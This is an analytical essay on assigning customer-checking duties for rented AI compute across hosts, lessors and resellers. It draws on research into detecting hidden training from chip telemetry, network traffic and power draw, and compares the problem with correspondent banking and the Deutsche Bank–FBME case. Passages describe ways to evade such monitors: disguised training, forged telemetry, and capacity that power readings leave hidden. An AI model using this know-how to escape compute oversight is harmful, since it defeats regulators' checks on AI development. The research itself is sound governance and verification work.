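# Dividing customer-checking duties among colocation hosts, bare-metal lessors and GPU resellers

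## The firms between a chip and its user

AI developers usually rent compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, by the hour or by the cluster, because a data centre of their own would cost more than most of them can raise. The firm they pay often owns neither the chips nor the building. One company may own the building and another the servers inside it, while a third rents out the servers and a fourth buys time on them to resell.

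Governments want at least one firm in that chain to know who the user is. The checks this requires are called customer due diligence, a practice best established in banking. A firm identifies its customer, verifies the identity, finds out who owns the customer and what it wants, and keeps watching for changes. It is clear who checks whom when there is one supplier and one customer, but in a chain of four or five firms, each can plausibly claim that the checking is another firm's job.

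### The roles in the chain

The chain starts with the chip supplier, which makes or sells AI chips or servers that contain them. Nvidia is the best known. The supplier contracts with a distributor, a server maker or a large buyer. It is paid at the sale and owns nothing further down the chain afterwards.

The buyer owns the servers. It may run them itself, or it may be a leasing company that collects rent and does not operate them. Sometimes a bank or fund has lent the purchase money, with the chips as security. This financier earns interest and has a contract only with the owner. Even so, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest US export rule, warns firms that finance data centres abroad as well as those that own, operate or supply them.

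A colocation host supplies space, power, cooling and physical security for servers that its tenants own or lease. Rent usually depends on how much electrical power the tenant reserves. The contract normally includes a service-level agreement, a promise about how reliably the facility will perform, and the host loses money if it breaks the promise. *A Multi-Head Attention Approach for SLA Compliance Monitoring in Data Centers* (2026) describes a system that predicts such breaches from power, temperature and humidity readings, which gives a fair idea of what host and tenant negotiate about. The host has a contract with whoever placed the servers there, but normally not with the people who use them.

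A bare-metal lessor rents out whole physical servers and leaves the operating system and everything above it to the customer. It may own the servers or lease them from someone else. The customer typically commits to a number of machines for a fixed period and pays whether or not it uses them.

GPU cloud providers, also called neoclouds, specialise in AI chips. They sell both bare metal and a managed service in which they also run the software that assigns work to the chips. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), cloud firms commonly charge by the GPU-hour, one chip for one hour, and charge separately for storage and network traffic. The bill therefore also records how much compute each customer has taken.

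A reseller buys compute from a provider and sells it to customers under its own contract. It usually runs no hardware and earns the difference between the two prices. A marketplace matches owners of spare chips with renters and takes a commission. The renter's contract may be with the marketplace or with the chip owner, depending on the marketplace's terms.

The end user, last in the chain, is the person or company whose work runs on the chips, regardless of who signed the contract. It owns its code, data and model, and pays for the rest. Where the chain ends is debatable, since a developer may rent chips and then sell the public access to a chatbot that runs on them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) count a firm as a compute provider if it lets customers decide what the hardware does, but not if it only offers a ready-made model.

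A single firm often fills several of these roles, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes about AI supply chains in general. Meta has data centres on the scale of the largest cloud companies, the "hyperscalers", but uses them mainly for its own applications, so it is mostly its own host, owner, provider and user. Lambda combines fewer roles. *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025), a survey of the industry, lists it as both a hardware seller and a GPU cloud.

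CoreWeave is an example of the layered form. The same survey lists it as a GPU cloud provider to start-ups and model laboratories. In 2024 CoreWeave contracted to place servers in buildings run by Core Scientific, a bitcoin-mining company that had moved into hosting. Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer that year and was also OpenAI's cloud partner. The layers are therefore a host (Core Scientific), a neocloud (CoreWeave), a second cloud (Microsoft) and a developer (OpenAI), although the contracts may not all concern the same chips.

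### What a duty to check consists of

Much of the debate about who should check customers dates to October 2023, when Egan and Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government require compute providers to run customer checks modelled on those of banks. Microsoft had already called for something similar. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI chips.

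The proposal was narrow on purpose. Checks would apply only above a threshold of total computation, set at first around the amount that had gone into models such as GPT-4, which in 2023 would have caught a handful of customers. For those customers, Egan and Heim adapted a list of duties from US banking law. Put in working order, it comes to this:

- Identify the customer: company name, proof of incorporation, registered office, directors and board.
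- Verify the answers against government registries at home and abroad.
- Find the beneficial owners, the natural persons who ultimately own or control the company. The US definition that Egan and Heim used covers anyone with substantial control or at least 25 per cent of the ownership.
- Ask what the compute is for and, "where relevant", look into anyone to whom the customer sublets it.
- Monitor use at a high level, for instance for signs of training by a customer who had spoken only of running a finished model.
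- Keep records of compute provided and compute denied.
- Report customers who match a risk profile that the government has set, such as a presence on a sanctions list, funds of unclear origin, or a request for far more compute than leading models need.
- Refuse service where the rules require it, and stop service already under way.

The list does not require one firm to perform every duty. One company could collect the documents, another could monitor usage, and a third could hold the power to cut off access. Most of the remaining questions concern whether such a split can work and what each firm can observe, which varies greatly from layer to layer.

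Egan and Heim expected the burden to be light. They were thinking of large suppliers such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, which have staff to spare for compliance, and of very few customers above the threshold. That seems right for hyperscalers, but less obviously so for a small reseller with one big client, which may be the only firm in its chain that has ever spoken to the user. Banking also gives some reason for caution. Egan and Heim put the cost of US financial-crime compliance at $40.7 billion in 2022, and they recount that banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

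### Two purposes, one of them hypothetical

Customer checks could help enforce existing export controls. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which advanced chips may go to which countries and buyers. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how BIS reviews licence applications for certain chips bound for China.

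Rented compute strained this system. By the mid-2020s, companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on the same chips in data centres elsewhere, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A US rule on remote access has addressed that practice directly since 19 November 2026.

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment submitted to BIS that December, argued that chip rentals are easier to control than chip sales. Once a chip has been exported, the seller cannot change how it is used except through controls built into the chip, which are still being researched. A company that rents out chips keeps them, knows how many hours each customer has used, and can end access at any time. The argument assumes that the company knows who its customers are.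 In the paper's comparison table, controlling users by country depends on "sufficient end user checks".

The other purpose is to enforce training licences, which are official permissions to train an AI model above a set amount of compute. International training licences have been proposed, but none is in force. Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers could confirm that a developer holds a licence and shut out any developer that does not. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let owners keep their chips and use them for permitted work, but require them to house the chips in facilities that meet monitoring and security requirements. Under that plan, control would happen at the host, which has no role in most accounts of customer checks.

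An export control depends mainly on who the user is and who owns it, so the first three items on the list matter most for that purpose. A training licence depends instead on what the user is doing and how much computation it has used, information that changes every hour and can't be found in any registry.

### Host H, lessor L, reseller R and developer D

In a hypothetical chain, host H houses 1,024 Nvidia B200 chips that lessor L owns. L rents them to reseller R, which rents them to developer D. Each firm is in a different country.

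| Firm | Role | What it holds | Contracts with | Who pays whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | Colocation host | Building, power, cooling | L | L pays H for space and power |
| L | Bare-metal lessor | The chips and servers | H and R | R pays L for the servers |
| R | Reseller | A lease, no hardware | L and D | D pays R for compute |
| D | Developer and end user | Code, data, model | R | Receives no payment in the chain |

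H has never signed anything with R or D, and L has never signed anything with D. Only R deals with the user.

The cluster is physically modest. Nvidia sells the B200 in eight-chip servers, and each server draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts. L therefore owns 128 servers, which together draw up to about 1.8 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment.

US export law uses another measure, total processing performance, or TPP. It is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number in the calculation. Shorter numbers allow faster but less exact arithmetic, as Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains, and the multiplication offsets the speed advantage. For example, SemiAnalysis' technical profile *NVIDIA B200* gives the B200's speed as 4,500 trillion operations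 per second with 8-bit numbers and 9,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, so the product is 36,000 in both cases.

Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. For the cluster in H's building:

1,024 × 36,000 = 36,864,000, or about 36.9 million TPP.

That is roughly three times the new remote-access rule's threshold of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

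TPP is a crude unit. It leaves out memory, for one thing: Nvidia's H100 and H200 contain the same processor die, and the H200 is the better chip for running finished models because its memory is larger and faster. Nor does TPP register time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) separates the capacity that a customer has at a given moment, which suits a cap on rentals, from the computation that it has performed over a period, which suits a training threshold. The second quantity comes from a formula that Heim and colleagues proposed:

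Compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

Suppose D trains with 8-bit numbers and keeps the chips at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The cluster would perform about 1.8 × 10^18 operations a second. D would need about 21 months to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's since-revoked 2023 executive order on AI. In a three-month lease, D could perform about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, a seventh of the threshold.

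So D's lease exceeds the export rule's capacity figure on its first day but might never approach a training threshold of that size. Anyone who knows the number and type of chips can work out the TPP before signing. They can't work out the running total of computation then, because it depends on how heavily and how long D uses the machines, and possibly on what D rents elsewhere.

### Which of them is the "compute provider"?

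Egan and Heim defined a compute provider as "an entity providing access to computing power and infrastructure" and deliberately left the term open. They wrote that it would usually mean a cloud company but could be read more broadly to include hardware suppliers and technology companies that use their own chips in-house, and they called for more research on this point. They thought a new executive order would probably be needed to reach firms outside the cloud business.

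The openness works well for integrated firms. A company like Meta could not escape the scheme by pointing out that it has no customers, as Heim and colleagues say explicitly in their later paper. Layered chains get much less attention. Egan and Heim mention subletting in their list of requirements only as something for the provider to look into. They don't say whether the subletting firm is also a provider, or which firm's answer counts if the two disagree.

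Their case for feasibility also assumes one seller dealing with one buyer. They argue that orders of this size, which run to tens of millions of dollars, pass through a sales team, so the provider already knows about them. In the example, that is true of R, whose staff negotiated with D. L's staff negotiated just as carefully, but with R. They know that someone wants 1,024 chips, but they don't know who unless R tells them.

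Heim and colleagues are more specific. They concentrate on "entities that own and operate data centers" and describe providers that keep large numbers of chips in their own facilities and run them for customers. This was a sensible focus in 2024, when, by their account, the most advanced AI research took place at the hyperscalers or in partnership with them. But H owns a building and no chips, L owns chips and no building, and R owns neither, so the chain may contain no compute provider that fits this description. Egan and Heim's wording can be read broadly enough to cover all three firms, but then each could argue that the duty belongs to one of the others.

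## What each firm can see and stop

Whether H, L or R could carry out a duty to check depends on what it can learn about the customer and the computation (its visibility) and what it can prevent (its control). A firm can have much more of one than the other. R knows D's name but has no machine to switch off, while H has never heard of D, even though it could cut power to the whole cluster.

### From the building to the sales desk

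H cannot trace D from what it can see of L's operations. It knows how much power L has reserved, how much L's servers draw and how much heat the cooling system removes. Its staff can count the racks and see how cables connect them. The visitor log will mostly list L's technicians. Some hosts also sell a repair service, and their staff may see model names and serial numbers when they swap parts for tenants.

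H can refuse entry or shut servers down by cutting power to a circuit. But cutting power stops everything on the circuit, which might include work for L's other customers, and H may owe L compensation under the service-level agreement.

L knows which chips it bought, which servers it handed to R and when. After that, R or D controls the operating system, and L can no longer look inside the servers. L usually keeps a connection to each server's management controller, a small separate computer that reports temperatures and failed parts and can turn the server off. If L also runs the network switches, it can measure how much data moves between servers. L can reclaim servers one at a time, which is more precise than anything H can do, but if R has put two customers on the same server, L can't remove only one of them.

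A managed cloud would see much more, because it runs the software that assigns jobs to chips. It knows which account submitted a job, how many chips the job used and for how long, and it can stop that job without stopping others. The example has no managed cloud, but if R installed its own scheduling software on L's servers, R would gain most of this visibility without owning any chips. Whether a firm has administrator access is therefore a better guide to what it can see and stop than whether it is called a reseller.

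Without that software, R has D's documents, D's payments and whatever D told the sales staff about its plans. Often R can only close the account, which stops D if D logs in through R's own website. If R instead forwarded D the login details for L's servers, closing the account ends the billing, but D may keep computing until L takes the machines back.

| Firm | Learns in the ordinary course | Usually can't learn | Can stop |
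|---|---|---|---|
| Host (H) | Power, heat, cabling, visitors, perhaps serial numbers | The user, the software | A circuit or physical access |
| Bare-metal lessor (L) | Chip models and numbers, faults, lease dates, network volume | The software, anyone behind R | Individual servers |
| Managed cloud (not in the example) | Jobs, chips and hours for each account | Anyone behind the account holder | A single job or account |
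| Reseller (R) | Name, documents, payments, stated purpose | What the hardware is doing | An account, sometimes only on paper |

The firms closest to the hardware often don't know who is using it, and the firm that does know often can't see the hardware. If R discovers that D lied about its owners, R has to ask L to shut the servers down. If L notices odd network traffic, it has to ask R who is behind it, and R may be slow to answer because D could be its biggest client.

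### What providers know without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues looked at what compute providers already collect, using privacy policies and conversations with large and small firms. They sorted the information into five kinds:

- Customer information, such as names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses.
- Billing-related technical data, such as the hardware a customer requested and the hours it used.
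- Cluster-level data, such as power consumption and network traffic between servers.
- Server-level data, such as how busy each chip's cores and memory are.
- The work itself: code, training data and settings.

Providers already routinely gather the customer, billing and cluster-level data, and some gather server-level data too. They generally don't keep or inspect the work itself. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could probably tell large-scale training from inference (running a finished model) and estimate how much computation a customer had used, without opening the customer's files. Providers could not tell which dataset a customer trained on or whether the customer had run a particular safety test. A customer might one day prove such things through "confidential computing", in which protected hardware confirms one fact about a job and reveals nothing else.

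The same research presents an optimistic view of providers' control. A provider can cut off an account or take a milder step, such as pausing one job or reducing the number of chips while it investigates. Blocking a particular model is harder, because the provider would have to know which model the customer was running.

All of this assumes a provider that owns and operates its data centre. In the example, R holds the customer information, L and R each hold billing data about their own customer, H has the power readings and L may have the network traffic. Whoever controls the operating system has the server-level data, and that could well be D itself. Every item on the list may exist somewhere in the chain without any one firm being able to combine them all.

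The pieces also differ in reliability. According to Heim and colleagues, customers can fake much of the identity information but would find it difficult or impossible to alter the billing-related technical data. R, the only firm that knows D, therefore relies on the records that are easiest to forge. If R accepted a false name, L and H would not notice, even if their own records were accurate.

### Adding up D's computation

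Suppose that D now trains with 16-bit numbers, for which a B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, half its 8-bit speed. At 40 per cent utilisation over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the formula for total computation gives:

1,024 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.2 × 10^24 operations.

At that rate D would need about 126 days to reach 10^25.

| Number | Value | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
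| Chips | 1,024 | L exactly; R and D from their contracts; H by estimate |
| Peak speed | 2.25 × 10^15 a second | Anyone who knows the chip model and the number format, but D chooses the format |
| Utilisation | 40 per cent | D; the other firms can only infer it |
| Time | 90 days | L and R from the lease; H can see when the servers drew power |

L can work out an upper limit on D's computation. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would pass 10^25 operations after about 50 days. Suppose a training licence were compulsory above that figure. From day 50 to day 126, L couldn't rule out that D had exceeded it, although D would still be below it. If D used 8-bit numbers instead, both dates would arrive in half the time, and L would have no obvious way of knowing.

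Heim and colleagues call the ceiling a theoretical compute budget and contrast it with an empirical one, which uses measurements from the hardware. They suggest power consumption as one such measurement when a provider has no software access to a server, but caution that it doesn't rise in proportion to computation.

A later paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), calculates how much hidden work a power reading leaves room for and reports measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips. The energy used by one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so the same electricity could run a few energy-intensive operations or many that use less energy. A determined operator could conceal at least 41 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. If that share held for L's cluster, the hidden work would come to about 7.3 × 10^24 operations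 in 90 days, slightly more than D's entire job. With much more access, including permission to re-run the declared work and compare, the inspector could reduce the possible hidden share to about 6 per cent.

H's electricity meter therefore can't replace the utilisation figure if D wants to mislead. The meter is more useful for catching an honest mistake, for instance if D told R that the servers would be idle for a month but they drew full power throughout.

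### Telling training from inference

A training licence also requires somebody to know what kind of work the chips are doing. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, researchers could sort AI workloads by model type with about 95 per cent accuracy, mostly on jobs they had run themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to commercial data centres, and thought that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Later experiments have improved on that accuracy. They have also tried signals that different firms could collect, which is more useful for a chain of firms.

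Nvidia chips provide readings such as power, temperature, memory use and how busy the processor is. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these once a second in 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to the B200. A random forest, a program in which many decision trees vote on the answer, used the readings to separate training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 97.6 per cent on ordinary workloads missing from its training data, and a version built without any B200 data classified more than 99 per cent of B200 recordings correctly. On the most difficult unfamiliar disguises for training, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. The program also mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training, so a large cloud that reported every alarm would report many innocent customers to a regulator.

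L has a more basic difficulty, because the readings come from software on the server. In a bare-metal lease the tenant controls that software and could send L made-up readings. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results depend on nobody tampering with the readings. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the protected hardware and monitoring software that could guarantee this do not yet exist. The 98.2 per cent figure therefore applies more to a managed cloud than to a bare-metal lessor.

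Network traffic is a better signal for L, provided L runs the switches. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the number of chips, steady throughput and communication patterns as signs of large-scale training, and notes that network switches could supply some of the measurements. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in commercial use. The work was done with Huawei Cloud on a platform whose operators knew which machines each tenant rented but not what jobs ran on them. The switches recorded when data moved, between which addresses and how much.

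LLMPrism puts any two chips that communicate into the same group, because chips in one training job exchange data with each other and not with chips in other jobs. It then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, since traffic inside a server never reaches a switch. Gaps in the traffic mark the end of each training step, and transfer sizes indicate how the developer has divided the model and data among the chips. Jiang and colleagues report 100 per cent accuracy in identifying jobs and how their work is divided from one minute of traffic.

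The platform was for training, however, so the system had to tell training jobs apart but never had to recognise inference. It was meant to find the causes of slow jobs, so the tenants also had no reason to fool it.

A physical sensor avoids the problem of invented readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering seventeen language models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and everything else with 97 per cent accuracy on models absent from its training data. Training stood out mainly because of the optimiser update, when the chip rewrites the model's parameters in each step. They then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, and tested each one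 on a classifier that had learnt from the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 per cent under the hardest. Adding a rule aimed at the optimiser update raised detection under the hardest disguise to at least 98 per cent.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) takes the opposite approach. The inspector records the operator's declared work and treats any departure from it as suspicious, so the inspector doesn't need to predict how an operator might cheat. On one H200 running one small model, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of undeclared training and detected all 188 hidden episodes in a day's test, typically within three seconds.

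The monitor handles unfamiliar but innocent work badly. When Kimpson left prompt processing, a normal part of running a chatbot, out of the reference recording, the monitor flagged all of it. The failure was worse if the operator secretly trained during the reference recording, because the monitor could then miss later training without raising false alarms that might reveal the problem. In the example, D would have to declare its work to R, and R would have to pass the declaration to L, probably again whenever D changed its software. L would also have to let somebody install the sensors. Both H200 experiments used a single card with its own supply cable, a much simpler setup than 1,024 chips in 128 servers.

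### Do hosts "never see workloads"?

H can estimate the scale of L's operation from its electricity use, even if it never sees the workloads. If H knows the server model, it can divide L's full load of about 1.8 megawatts by the 14.3 kilowatts that one server draws at most, which gives roughly 128 servers and 1,024 chips. This estimate will tend to be low, because servers don't always draw their maximum. If H doesn't know the model, the same load could come from older chips that do less work for the same power.

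H might also learn something about the work being done from how power use changes over time. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), but the load can fall within seconds to an idle level of 20 to 25 per cent of full power and recover just as fast. For L's servers, that would mean a drop from 1.8 megawatts to around 0.4. Inference load varies less predictably, as users come and go. Inference servers also tend not to peak at the same time. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) cites an earlier study that found about 21 per cent spare power capacity for inference and only 3 per cent for training.

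None of these clues proves much alone. The closest thing to a test of H's position is a simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). In a typical large training run, all the chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in rhythm. The rhythm drifts as parts slow down or heat up, so the paper uses a sonar method for tracking a drifting tone through noise. With five minutes of data, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

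Two meter readings a second were enough, but one reading a second cut detection to about a third, so a meter that H reads every few minutes for billing would be useless. If H checks every five minutes, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day for each tenant. Combining a day's readings reduced this to roughly one false alarm per thousand days of permitted work.

The most effective disguise escaped detection for a full day in 13 per cent of simulated runs, but in a small experiment with real training it needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. If the same increase applied to D, a 90-day job would take about 174 days and the lease would cost nearly twice as much.

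The obvious weakness is that the power data came from a simulated data centre. The researchers based the training load on published measurements but had to devise the inference load themselves. Some other work, including inference in large scheduled batches, has a similar power pattern and would also set off the detector. Batteries could also smooth out the load before it reached the meter. H might install them to help the electricity grid and unintentionally hide the pattern from its own detector.

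So "never see workloads" is accurate about code, data and the user's identity, but probably too strong about the kind of work. H could likely distinguish much undisguised training from ordinary inference if it bought a suitable meter, though someone needs to test this in a working data centre before the law relies on it.

### How much hosts should be allowed to see

Better sensors could expose more than a regulator wants to know. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover the design and even the parameters of AI models, which may be the most valuable things a developer owns. Without any attack, LLMPrism worked out part of the training arrangements that tenants on the Huawei platform had kept private. H might also house D's competitors or compete with L for business, so D has good reason to object to H collecting such data.

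The objection is strongest against current probes and detailed network logs. Even there, a regulator could limit how much the sensor records, since Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256. The objection is much weaker against a building meter that takes two readings a second, while their probe takes ten million. A slow meter would still show when a training run began, stopped or crashed, which might be useful to a rival, but it seems very unlikely to reveal a model's parameters.

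Heim and colleagues propose that regulators could request summary data on use while providers keep the details confidential unless an investigation requires them. H could do this by analysing the readings on site, deleting them after a short period and reporting only that a load looks like training. H wouldn't need D's name, but L would have to accept the report and pass it on to R.

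## Nested bank accounts and how far the comparison holds

L carries D's work without knowing who D is, much as a correspondent bank moves money for people it has never met. The correspondent holds an account for another bank, the respondent, which uses it to serve its own customers. This lets a small bank in Tanzania offer payments in US dollars without opening a branch in New York.

The respondent may also let another bank use the account. Regulators call this a nested account because that bank has access to the correspondent only through the respondent.

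### A payment through three banks

Suppose a machinery dealer has an account at bank C and owes $80,000 to a supplier who banks with A in the United States. C has no account at A. It does have a dollar account at B, and B has one at A. The payment then goes like this:

1. The dealer tells C to pay the supplier, and C takes $80,000 from the dealer's account.
2. C sends B a payment instruction, and B takes $80,000 from C's account.
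3. B sends A a payment instruction, and A takes $80,000 from B's account.
4. A adds $80,000 to the supplier's account.

No cash crosses a border. Each bank changes figures in its own books, and in A's books the money comes from B.

The instruction A receives should name the dealer and both other banks, so A may well have a name to look up on a sanctions list. But A can't tell whether the name is right. Only C has seen the dealer's registration papers and knows what normally passes through the account. A has no contract with the dealer and can't demand documents. If the dealer gave C a false name, C and B will pass it on in good faith. If B leaves C out of the instruction, A will take the dealer for one of B's own customers.

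A could refuse nested business, but that would shut out many honest banks. According to FFIEC's *Due Diligence Programs for Correspondent Accounts for Foreign Financial Institutions*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, smaller institutions may depend on nesting to reach the international financial system. US rules therefore allow it and require A to manage the risk.

### What a correspondent must check

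The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering for countries to write into their own laws. Its Recommendation 13 covers correspondent banking across borders. In the text that CFATF, FATF's Caribbean counterpart, publishes, a correspondent must carry out ordinary due diligence on the respondent and also:

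- learn enough to understand the respondent's business, its reputation and how well its regulators supervise it, including any past investigation for money laundering;
- assess the respondent's own controls against money laundering;
- get approval from senior management before opening the relationship;
- be clear about which bank is responsible for what;
- where the respondent's customers can use the account directly, be satisfied that the respondent has checked those customers and can hand over the results on request.

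Nothing here requires A to investigate the dealer. Many banks came to believe that they had to "know your customer's customer", and FATF published its *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016) to correct that belief. FATF states that a correspondent has no duty to conduct due diligence on each of the respondent's customers, at the start of the relationship or later.

A must watch for payments that don't fit the business B described, such as unusual amounts or a sudden change in pattern. If A's monitoring system flags a payment, A sends B a request for information, normally after the payment has gone through. A might ask how long B has had the customer, who owns the customer's company, where the funds came from and what the payment was for. A slow or vague answer is a warning about B, and A may report the payment to the authorities and reassess its relationship with B.

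So A might ask about the dealer by name, but only if a particular payment looked odd. FATF says this doesn't amount to due diligence on the dealer. The distinction saves A a lot of work if it serves thousands of banks, as large correspondents do.

The FATF guidance calls for closer attention to nested banks than to ordinary customers. B has to tell A that nested relationships exist, and A has to know where the nested banks do business and understand how B controls them. A must also have a way to detect nested banks that B has not disclosed. FATF suggests that B might hold a separate account for nested business, so that A can tell it apart from B's own.

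The US rule, 31 CFR 1010.610, is less demanding on this point. As FFIEC explains, every US bank with foreign correspondent accounts must assess each respondent's risk and review from time to time whether the activity matches the account's stated purpose. The rule compels an inquiry into nested banks only for some higher-risk foreign banks, which fall into three groups:

- banks with an offshore licence, which bars them from serving the citizens of the country that issued it or dealing in its currency;
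- banks whose licence comes from a country that an international body has designated as uncooperative on money laundering, with US agreement;
- banks whose licence comes from a country that the US Treasury has singled out for special measures.

For these banks, A must find out whether B provides accounts to other foreign banks that use B's account at A. If so, A must take reasonable steps to get the information it needs to assess the risk, including, "as appropriate", the identities of those banks. A must also identify anyone who owns 10 per cent or more of B, unless B's shares trade publicly. This threshold is stricter than the 25 per cent one that Egan and Heim borrowed for compute customers.

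For other respondents, A may want to ask about nesting when it assesses risk. Two signs FFIEC mentions are payments involving countries where B has no known business and volumes far above what A would expect of B. If A can't complete its checks, it needs procedures for when to refuse the account, suspend payments, report suspicions or close the account.

A has more to do when the account is payable-through, meaning that B's customers can write cheques and make deposits at A as if they were A's own customers. B still does the original checking, but FATF expects A to have procedures for identifying the ultimate user, and B to supply that person's details on request. For the higher-risk banks, the US rule also requires A to obtain from B the identity of anyone who can direct payments through the account, along with the source and beneficial owner of the money.

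Shell banks are forbidden outright. FATF defines a shell bank as one that has no physical presence in the country that licensed it and doesn't belong to a regulated financial group under effective supervision. Physical presence means that people with real decision-making power work there, so a local agent or a few junior staff aren't enough. A correspondent must not deal with a shell bank, and must satisfy itself that its respondents don't let shell banks use their accounts. The United States has its own ban at 31 CFR 1010.630, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Special Standards of Diligence; Prohibitions; and Special Measures*.

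In practice, banks collect much of the information through a standard form, which spares them from writing their own questions but relies on the respondent's own answers. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, publishes a questionnaire in which a respondent describes its ownership, products and controls and states whether other banks use its accounts. FATF calls the questionnaire a possible starting point for assessing controls. For riskier relationships, it suggests further steps such as reading the respondent's independent audit, interviewing its compliance officers or visiting its offices.

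### Deutsche Bank and FBME

Deutsche Bank's dealings with FBME Bank show how a correspondent can receive many warnings and still continue the relationship. The case doesn't depend on nesting, since Deutsche Bank was in A's position and FBME in B's. Deutsche Bank therefore had one fewer layer to see through than A does in the example.

FBME began in Cyprus in 1982 as a subsidiary of a private Lebanese bank. It moved its registration to the Cayman Islands and then, in 2003, to Tanzania. According to FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Against FBME Bank Ltd* (2016), a rule from the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, FBME had $2 billion in assets by 2014, which probably made it Tanzania's largest bank. Yet it had only four branches there and did over 90 per cent of its business through Cyprus.

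Deutsche Bank inherited the relationship when it bought Bankers Trust in the 1990s. By 2005 it had rated FBME a high-risk client, according to the New York regulator's findings reported in Berthelsen (2020), *Deutsche Bank eagerly took on clients dumped by JP Morgan Chase*. In some years Deutsche Bank's monitoring systems flagged suspicious FBME payments more than twice a week. A committee that screened the bank's North American clients knew that FBME had been "associated with money laundering linked to Russian organised crime", according to the regulator, as quoted by WealthBriefingAsia.

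Deutsche Bank did some of what FATF would later recommend. It reprimanded FBME at times and asked for more information about FBME's clients, but it kept processing the payments.

JPMorgan Chase took on FBME as a client in the early 2000s and soon grew frustrated that FBME wouldn't fully explain certain transactions. It also disliked FBME's "hold mail" service, which let clients leave less of a paper trail by using the bank's address. JPMorgan stopped serving FBME in 2009. Deutsche Bank continued for five more years and became the last major Western bank to act as FBME's correspondent, according to *Deutsche Bank Fined for Dealings with Epstein and Money Laundering Banks*, an article by the investigative journalism network OCCRP.

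Deutsche Bank processed 478,379 dollar payments for FBME, worth more than $618 billion in total, according to figures OCCRP takes from the regulator's order. The payments averaged about $1.3 million each, and their total was roughly 300 times FBME's total assets in 2014.

Deutsche Bank could see the payments, but FBME had made them hard to interpret. Cyprus's central bank inspected the Cypriot branch between June and September 2014. It found that FBME had let customers put the bank's address on transfers instead of their own, which removed a detail that correspondents use for screening. FBME had also accepted false information about who owned high-risk customers. By June 2014 it had reviewed only 3 per cent of its high-risk customer files. According to FinCEN, one customer was a front company for a Syrian research centre under US sanctions and used its FBME account to send money through the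 US financial system.

FBME gave FinCEN outside audits of its Cypriot branch from 2013 and 2014 as evidence that its controls worked, but FinCEN concluded that the same audits showed serious, recurring weaknesses.

Deutsche Bank's own alerts had suggested a money laundering problem at FBME for years, but it ended the relationship only after FinCEN publicly named FBME a "primary money laundering concern" in July 2014, under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act. FinCEN also proposed to bar US banks from holding accounts for FBME. A court blocked the first version of the bar in August 2015 because FinCEN had probably disclosed too little of its unclassified evidence and failed to consider at least one obvious alternative. No legal prohibition applied until the final version took effect in July 2016, two years after Deutsche Bank left.

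In July 2020, the New York Department of Financial Services penalised Deutsche Bank $150 million over its business with FBME, Jeffrey Epstein and the Estonian branch of Danske Bank. Axios' *Deutsche Bank pays New York $150 million for dealings with Jeffrey Epstein* (2020) quotes the department's superintendent as saying that the bank had failed to monitor customers it had itself rated high-risk. Deutsche Bank acknowledged deficiencies but said it had found no intentional effort to help unlawful activity. FBME disputed the Treasury's allegations.

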